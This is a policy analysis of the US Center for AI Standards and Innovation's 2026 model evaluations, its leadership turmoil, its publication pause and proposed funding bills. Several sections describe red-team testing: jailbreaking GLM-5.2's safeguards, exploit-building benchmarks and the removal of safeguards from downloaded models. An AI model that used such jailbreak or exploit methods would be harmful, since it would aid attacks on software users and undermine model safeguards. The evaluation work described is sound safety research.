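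The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By May it therefore had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) quotes a trade group, the Business Software Alliance, calling the center "the right institutional home" for this work. Industry support is easier to get when the tests are voluntary, but it could still help the center in Congress.

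Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they regularly comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce. The center can borrow a weapons expert for a week this way at little cost, but the arrangement is less dependable in an emergency, when the expert's own agency may need her.

Some of the center's other work in early 2026 concerned testing methods. Edwards reported that in March it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If the methods work, a developer could host a test without learning the questions. The center also contributed to NIST guidance on the statistics of model tests.

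In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading the use of AI in the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None explicitly covers finding dangerous abilities in American models, although secure deployment could include it.

Most of the center's published test results are about Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's own comparison had shown the model roughly level with its American rivals, but the model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. The center chose its tests before it saw the results,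 so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

### How the center tested GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download on June 16, 2026, and the center finished assessing it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the center's methods in unusual detail, giving the settings for most of the tests as well as the scores.

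The testers first downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers, which kept their questions away from Z.ai. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve the same one to its customers. Compression or a setup mistake can make a model perform worse. To rule this out, the testers repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and reproduced its results.

In the tests of ability, the testers then ran the American models Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. They left in place the refusals that developers train into the models, so the scores may still understate what the models can do.

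For tasks with many steps, each model worked as an agent with a fixed limit, which on two of the tests was one million "weighted tokens". The count includes all the text a model writes, 23 percent of the new text it reads, and 2 percent of everything it reads, including repeats. A model that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, 1 million of them new, would use 930,000 of the one million allowed. Without a common limit, the comparison would partly measure how much computing the testers had bought for each model.

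The table shows the scores on five of the nine tests of ability, in percent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn a known software flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
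| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Scorers check for up to 16 results per flaw, from crashing the software to running the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview achieved about 375 of at most 656 results, and GLM-5.2 about 140.

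The center wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private, so developers should not have been able to train on it. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test of the center's own.

To combine the results, the center used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

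p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the center's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger would solve it 91 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. In hacking it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those comparisons put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The gaps depend on release dates, however, and American companies can keep a stronger model unreleased for months. A single score also hides differences between abilities, so the center calculated hacking separately.

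The three mathematics tests, a third of the set, had become too easy to show much difference between the leading models by July 2026. Every model in the comparison scored between 95 and 100 percent on all three.

The center then tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first alone and then with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The model refused most of them. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no openly malicious purpose. With only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could be as high as 26 percent, but even at that rate an attacker would get plenty of help. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, so even strong safeguards would offer limited protection.

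A second assessment was much faster. The center and the UK AI Security Institute published results on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seven days after its release on July 16. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

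The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, where the center had measured 21.4 percent earlier that month. The difference is almost three times the first test's margin of error, so it probably comes from a change in the setup. Gaps of two or three points between models are therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

### The response to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview tested the government's capacity to oversee frontier AI. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it to selected organizations, which used it to look for software weaknesses.

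The government had to improvise a response. Within days, the White House set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting, according to IFP. Weeks after the release, CISA, which helps power and water companies defend their networks, still did not have access. The UK institute had published its findings by then. IFP does not say whether Anthropic or the government caused the delay.

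Poor relations between the administration and Anthropic probably made this harder. Earlier in the year, the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, shared his concern and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On April 17, an official said Wiles would meet Anthropic's chief executive (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The center was changing directors that month.

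The center tested Mythos Preview at some point before July 8, with the outer safeguards off, and reported the scores in its GLM-5.2 assessment. Mythos Preview scored far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but slightly behind it on the hacking puzzles, where the difference could be due to chance. Its clearest advantage was in using a known flaw and its patch to build an attack. Attackers can do the same whenever a software company publishes a fix, so the results are a reason for hospitals and utilities to install updates much faster.

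Such findings probably had little effect on the government's decisions. In mid-June the administration restricted two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to U.S. citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Commerce Department formally imposed the restriction. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested Fable 5 days before Anthropic took it offline, and that the results seem to have had little influence.

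Politico listed seven officials who weighed in on the response to Mythos, according to Transformer. The list includes Bessent, Lutnick, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, but nobody from the center. Chris Fall, the center's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The center was also only marginally involved when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later approved it.

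These accounts describe private discussions, and outsiders cannot see what the center told officials in classified briefings. Its tests may have mattered more when Fable 5 returned, since Anthropic cited the center's favorable view of the safeguards. Model tests could not have settled the June decision, because they can measure how well Mythos attacks software but not how likely a foreign customer is to misuse it, or whether cutting off allies is worth the damage to an American company.

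More money would have let the center test these models sooner and more thoroughly. It would not have put Fall on Politico's list.

The June 2 executive order gave the new classified testing of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that CISA, already much smaller after the staff cuts, had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. CISA had also waited weeks to see Mythos. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work the center was already doing.

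### Two directors in three months

Much of what is known about the center's leadership in 2026 comes from people who did not give their names.

| 2026 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns left after about four days | Unnamed sources; a Commerce official confirmed a change of plan |
| Late April | Chris Fall became director | Commerce Department |
| June 9 | News of an order to pause public reports | Unnamed sources |
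| July 20 | News of Fall's resignation; Arvind Raman became acting director | Unnamed sources, then a Commerce spokesperson |
| October 12 | News of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
| November 8 | News that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the Commerce Department's milder account, in which Burns was still completing the steps to join when the department chose Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

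The two versions differ over why he left and whether he had started, but in both, the administration chose an expert and dropped him within days. If the Post is right, someone also failed to check where he had last worked, or to pass it on. Few people outside the AI companies have tested frontier models, so if a past job at Anthropic rules someone out, the center loses one of the best groups of candidates.

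Fall was a more conventional choice because he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. During his three months as director, the center signed the May agreements and assessed GLM-5.2, while other officials restricted Anthropic's models and told the center to pause its reports. The reason for his resignation is not public.

When Fall left, a Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell that Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as the center's acting director. Raman still held both jobs in November. Running NIST leaves him little time to argue for the center's findings at the White House or for its budget in Congress. The Associated Press reported that other people had left too, but it did not say how many.

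### The order to stop publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. The center was to continue testing and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

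Officials had a plausible reason for caution. They worried that new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's abilities could help an attacker choose which model to use. But the center could have published its general conclusions without the dangerous details, as the UK institute does.

Some publication also continued despite the pause. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, and CAISI (2026) summarized the assessment's main findings on NIST's website. The Kimi K3 results followed on July 23, with an update on August 12.

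Most likely, the order covered only American models or officials made an exception for Chinese ones. Both July assessments are of Chinese models, and Lutnick publicly used the Kimi K3 results as evidence that American companies were ahead. Officials may instead have lifted the pause for a few weeks. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone was still editing it on the day of release. Officials may have been reviewing it, or an editor may just have been updating a number.

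An order limited to American models would have changed less than the headlines suggested. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the center published joint pre-release tests of American models with its British counterpart. Since it was renamed in 2025, its main published evaluations have covered Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The public therefore had not seen most of the 40 evaluations even before June.

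Publishing mainly about Chinese models creates a bias, even if each report is accurate. Readers learn where Chinese models fall short and how easily they help with an attack, but don't get a similar government report on the safeguards of the American models they are more likely to use.

Publication seems to have almost stopped by autumn. In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, the latest news item on NIST's page about the center was still the July assessment of GLM-5.2, though the page is incomplete and omits the newer Kimi K3 results.

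### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the National Security Agency and argued that the center could work alongside it. Much of his case was about competition with China, and he argued that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. Budd addressed the letter to the two White House officials and only copied Lutnick, which suggests he thought the White House was making the decision.

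Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a longer list of questions on August 13. He asked why Burns and Fall had left, why the department had removed material about the testing agreements, and why officials had blocked the center's reports. He wrote that the White House had "ousted" both directors, but the news reports say Fall resigned.

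Khanna also cited press reports that the center had stopped publishing findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The White House's AI Action Plan tells the center to study Chinese models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate", but the published GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on them. The omission is hard to reconcile with the administration's request for about $5 million in 2027 for work that includes promoting AI that "protects free speech".

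Khanna asked for a reply by September 1. In November the Associated Press asked the White House about the center and got only a general statement about Trump's plans for AI. Some members of Congress have proposed writing the center's duties into law.

### Closer to the White House

Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage the center, according to CNA's account of an October 12 report in The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official. If that is right, White House officials helped run the center before the June order. The report also described a plan to move three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

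The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two former officials who said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe stages of the same plan, but neither confirms that anyone has moved.

Three people would be about a tenth of the staff, and a larger share of those who run teams or deal with companies. If the center kept paying their salaries, it would also have less money for testers. The move might also require notice to Congress, because section 505 covers moving employees as well as renaming offices.

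A good argument for the change is that, in the Mythos episode, the people with test results had little contact with the people making decisions. An official working near Kratsios could correct a wrong assumption during a meeting, whereas a memo from NIST might arrive a day late. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The President's fiscal 2028 budget request, due in February 2027, will be an early sign of whether the center has gained anything.

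Critics fear that officials will change or bury the center's findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees a risk that treating model safety as a national security matter will keep decisions secret and sideline privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

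The center was never legally independent. It belongs to a department whose secretary, Lutnick, serves the President and could have suppressed a report himself. NIST's reputation for neutral measurement and its scientists' limited contact with the President's political staff were the main protections for the center's findings. Moving senior testers to the White House would weaken both. Concern about the move is reasonable because Cairncross would supervise the testers, and the Journal named him as one of the officials who stopped the reports.

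The UK institute publishes many of its findings even though its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, so closeness to political leaders does not have to prevent publication. If the center could publish on a fixed schedule, except for classified details, outsiders would have some way to notice political pressure. Without publication, they would have to rely on leaks from current or former staff.

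The administration's main steps since the Associated Press report have relied on testers other than the center. By December 4, the Super Intelligence Force had met AI companies about the voluntary accord they signed in September, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They want an independent committee to first meet by January 31, 2027, and to judge whether they are following the accord.

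## Proposals to enlarge the center and write it into law

In 2026, members of Congress proposed authorizing $20 million or $100 million a year for the center, but none of their bills had become law by early December. In the most detailed public estimate of what the center needs, IFP estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million a year and one that could do all its assigned work would cost $84 million.

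### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP took the center's tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's June 2025 announcement, grouped them into four kinds of work and estimated the staff for each. It budgeted $350,000 per employee, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. Dividing its budget figures by $350,000 gives the number of staff.

| Work | Cost per year | Implied staff |
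|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP then adds one manager or support employee for every six to ten technical employees. For 148 technical employees, that is 15 to 25 more people, which brings staff costs to between $57 million and $61 million. Overhead adds 10 percent, raising the total to between $63 million and $67 million. Contracts and grants add 10 percent of that total, and computing adds 8 percent.

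The result is $74 million to $79 million, $5 million to $10 million short of IFP's total. To reach $84 million with the same percentages, the center would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical employees. IFP also says in one place that the center needs "at least" $84 million and in another that it needs "up to" that amount, so it is best to treat the figure as approximate.

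At these rates, the $84 million center would have about 184 employees, six times as many as in mid-2026. The $26 million version would have about 57. It could write baseline standards and run its core tests on new American and foreign models, but it could not work with DARPA on research or run AI hackathons. It could do little to set up a planned network through which banks and utilities would warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

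### How well the estimate holds up

IFP acknowledges that the flat salary overstates administrators' pay and understates senior researchers' pay, but the two errors nearly cancel out. If 25 support staff earned $120,000 each, the center would save $3.4 million a year, including benefits and running costs. If 15 experts each earned the legal maximum of $292,300, it would spend $2.6 million more.

The multiplier has a larger effect. IFP based it on NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, which was 1.78 in fiscal 2025. That ratio includes ordinary running costs, so the extra 10 percent for overhead may count some of them twice. Without the extra 10 percent, the total would fall to about $76 million. If each employee cost $250,000 to $270,000, as the Congressional Budget Office assumed for other NIST work, the total would be $60 million to $65 million.

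Computing, however, could raise the cost. Eight percent comes to about $5.7 million a year for the full center and $1.8 million for the limited one. Epoch AI spent $220,000 to run one model on one mathematics benchmark. At that price, the full center could afford about 26 such runs and the limited one eight. IFP ties computing to the cost of staff, but the need depends more on how many models companies release and how long the tests run. If computing took 25 percent instead of 8, the full center's total would rise to about $96 million.

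A range of $60 million to $100 million is therefore more realistic than a single figure. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, recommends a similar range, $50 million to $100 million a year, but does not provide a cost model.

All these sums also depend on which tasks the center takes on. The Action Plan recommends work to agencies but doesn't legally require it, so an administration could drop the hackathons or hand international standards to another office. On the other hand, IFP thinks the center could usefully employ many more people to detect backdoors and resist attacks. It budgeted for only a few because outside researchers can do much of that work.

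### The $850 million comparison

IFP estimates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. IFP divided the UK institute's budget by total British government spending, then multiplied the result by US federal spending.

IFP does not show its inputs, and its $850 million figure looks too high. The British government spends roughly £1.3 trillion a year and the US federal government roughly $7 trillion. The institute's £66 million for 2025–26 was about 0.005 percent of British spending, and the same share of American spending would be about $355 million. To get $850 million, IFP would have had to count only about £540 billion of British spending. It may have left out pensions, benefits and debt interest.

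Even the lower figure is a poor guide to what the center needs, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government pays, and a government that spends five times as much does not have five times as many models to test. The comparison shows only that Britain gives this work a higher priority.

### What the bills would change

In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to write the center into law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the House version, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Congress passed neither bill, so committee approval is weak evidence that the 2026 bills will succeed.

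| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act (draft) | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | No amount in the center's section |
| Legal status | In law for five years | In law | In law, with no end date in the center's section |
| Hiring powers | Up to 15 specially paid experts for the center | – | Up to 30 for all of NIST |
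| Location | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST | NIST |
| Power over companies | None | Licensing of private auditors | No new enforcement power |
| Latest known status | House committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026 | Released June 4, 2026; not introduced by July | Introduced February 26, 2026, and sent to committee |

**H.R. 9363**, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, would keep testing voluntary. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the June vote, would give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also reserve the 15 expert posts for the center, which would no longer have to compete for them with NIST's physicists.

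The bill's most useful changes may be requiring the White House to include the center's director whenever it convenes agencies on AI policy, and letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. In the Mythos episode, the center's test results seem to have had little influence on the officials who made the decisions. The law could not make those officials heed the center's findings, but it would be harder for them to claim they were unaware of them.

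The bill would do less about publication. It would allow the director to publish evaluations but not require it, and a commerce secretary who opposed publication could appoint a director who agreed. The center would also need a company's consent to publish information the company had shared, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This restriction on use should make companies more willing to cooperate, but it might also stop the Commerce Department from relying on such information when it considers an export control.

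**S. 3952**, from Senator Young and three colleagues, lists 17 functions for the center. They include testing for dangerous abilities, but also watermarks for AI-generated content, fraud prevention and a list of occupations that need more training. That is a lot of work for about 30 people without a stated amount of funding. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the bill also calls for prize competitions and at least 20 public datasets, though other science agencies would share that work.

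The Senate bill's confidentiality rule is stricter in one respect. The company would decide which of its material was confidential, and only the company and the center could see it. The center could still give other agencies aggregated information with the names removed. If lawyers decided the rule covered test results, the center might be unable to tell CISA which model was good at attacking power grids.

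**The Great American AI Act** is a draft of nearly 270 pages from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They would also need a licensed private auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The center would license and oversee the auditors, which would bring it closer to being a regulator than either of the other bills would.

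The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to this provision, MeriTalk reported in *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Transformer wrote in July that the provision had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. The $100 million for the center was much less controversial, but it was part of the same draft.

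Any of these bills would stop a commerce secretary from closing the center by administrative decision, which might help it recruit. But Congress would still decide each year how much to spend on it. Under H.R. 9363, the secretary would also still choose the director, who would have no fixed term, and this would limit the center's independence.

These bills have little time left, because all unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which tracks the House bill, lists no action after the June committee vote. A sponsor could still try to attach one of these bills to the year-end defense bill, which is how Congress passed the 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend.

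Otherwise the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts those majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic control may help the center. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said in June that she would have supported $100 million a year.

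### The $100 million amendment

One of two accounts of why H.R. 9363 authorizes only $20 million comes from Transformer, which cited two people familiar with the talks. It reported that a procedural rule blocked amendments to raise the amount before members could formally introduce them. The rule reportedly kept bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center.

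Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) instead reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million at the committee meeting. He called $20 million "insufficient", then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. FedScoop also reported that he offered and withdrew the $100 million amendment.

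Roll Call and FedScoop are probably right about what happened at the meeting, since it was public, but Transformer's sources may still be right about the reason. Members of Congress often offer an amendment they know cannot pass, make their case and withdraw it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher amount but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", which would make sense if a larger figure could have blocked the bill later. Transformer's sources may also have been thinking of other amendments that nobody offered.

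The committee's bill would authorize $20 million a year, which is $7 million less than the President requested for 2027 and $6 million less than IFP's limited center would cost. Appropriators can provide more than the bill authorizes, but the lower figure would give opponents of the President's request an easy argument. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the center would need "closer to $100 million". He has not published a calculation, and his comments in June suggest that the figure is a rough guess.

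### Money that needs no new bill

The administration could give the center more money without waiting for these bills. IFP suggests starting with NIST's main research account. It estimates that the account holds about $1.1 billion and that roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $26 million would take about 2 percent of the flexible money, and raising it to $84 million would take almost 10 percent.

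The obstacle is Congress's instruction to spend "up to $10 million" on the center. NIST could lawfully spend more, but it would be defying the committees that write its next budget, and it would have to notify them in advance. IFP suggests taking some of the money from AI work in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory that overlaps with the center's, but that laboratory had just lost almost a quarter of its staff.

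The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time costs. It would work well for buying servers or building a simulated company network for hacking tests, but it would be a poor way to pay salaries, because a manager could not promise a new tester that the money would be there the next year.

Other agencies could buy tests from the center under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for services. For example, two large hacking tests at $200,000 each and one specialist for a year would cost the Department of Homeland Security about $750,000. But the paying agency would choose what to test, so the center could have plenty of money for other agencies' requests and still be unable to fund tests of a model no agency had asked about.

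IFP considers the Economy Act payments a stopgap that would not be enough even for its limited center. The research account could pay for much more, but only if appropriators tolerated it.

### A foundation, and who would pay for it

Another option needs a law but little public money. The EPIC Act, reintroduced in this Congress, would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to accept money from companies, philanthropies and others. IFP thinks the foundation could pay for large fellowship programs and joint projects while appropriations still cover the center's core work.

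The obvious donors are the companies whose models the center tests. One of them, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A company may sincerely want better government testing, but it may also prefer a well-funded office with no power over it to a regulator.

The National Institutes of Health has a similar foundation, through which alcohol companies were to pay most of the cost of a $100 million study of moderate drinking. The agency ended the study in 2018 after an internal review found that its staff had solicited money from the companies. The review also raised concerns that the study's design favored a finding that moderate drinking was beneficial.

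A developer's gift could weaken the center's testing even if nobody changed a test result. If a developer paid for ten fellows to work on AI in factories, managers might spend their time on that project and give less attention to testing the developer's models. A foundation could reduce this risk by publishing every gift, pooling the money and refusing to pay for model tests or testers. But that refusal would make the foundation much less useful to the center, because testers are the center's main shortage.

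### Should the center leave NIST?

Some lawmakers want to move the center. The Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 would let the secretary study such a move without requiring it. Transformer reported that members have also discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State.

Progressives have gone further, envisioning a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

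The main argument for moving the center out of Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth. A secretary who wants American companies to sell more AI has reason to dislike a test result that might delay a release. The State Department has diplomats, and the War Department knows how armies might use AI.

The Energy Department has the best claim of the three because it has supercomputers and experts who can already handle nuclear secrets. But it also has a conflict of interest. It leads the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help to the program, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That is 250 times the center's annual appropriation. A department that depends on such gifts might be no freer than Commerce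 to criticize the donors' models.

NIST also has advantages that would be hard to transfer. Companies can show it an unreleased model without handing evidence to a regulator, and other countries know its work on measurement. The law grants its pay bands and expert posts to NIST itself, so a center elsewhere would need Congress to give it similar powers. Moving the center would also take up managers' time, and some staff might leave. Losing six of 30 people would be equivalent to losing a whole team.

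The right location depends on what Congress wants the center to do. An office that licenses auditors would fit poorly in NIST, because companies might stop sharing information with people who could act against their auditors. If testing remains voluntary, moving the center would bring too little benefit to justify the disruption.

### The case against a larger center

Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center should focus on standards because NIST is good at them. MeriTalk quoted him saying that its standards would help AI spread through many industries. On this view, the government should define a good test and let others run it, as it does with many products. A small staff could do that, and a good standard would reach thousands of companies that the center will never test.

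Nobody yet knows how to write a lasting standard for testing frontier models. The center ran its own tests and learned from them how much computing limits and refusals affect a score. If an office stopped testing, its standards would soon be out of date. Kratsios seems to accept some of this, because in July he spoke of recruiting people to do "the important work of testing and evaluation".

Others would leave testing to private auditors paid by the developers. This would save public money and would work best where auditors need no classified information.

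But someone would have to check the auditors, which is also expensive. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's budget was about $400 million in 2025, mostly from fees on those companies. There are far fewer AI developers to audit, so the center would need much less money. It would still need people who can repeat an auditor's test and notice a mistake, the same people it needs for its own tests. A fee on large developers could pay for them, but none of the three bills is known to include one.

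A more practical objection is that the center could not spend $84 million well at first. Growing from 30 people to 184 would take more than three years even if it gained four employees a month. With strong support from the prime minister, the UK institute needed about two and a half years to reach 100 technical staff. NIST also left about a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in 2025.

This is a good argument for growing in steps. Congress could provide about $27 million in the first year and more as the center filled its posts, and let it carry unspent money into the next year. The center could then make permanent job offers without rushing to spend the remaining money by the end of September. Growing in steps would also let Congress see what the first 25 or 30 new people had achieved before paying for another hundred.
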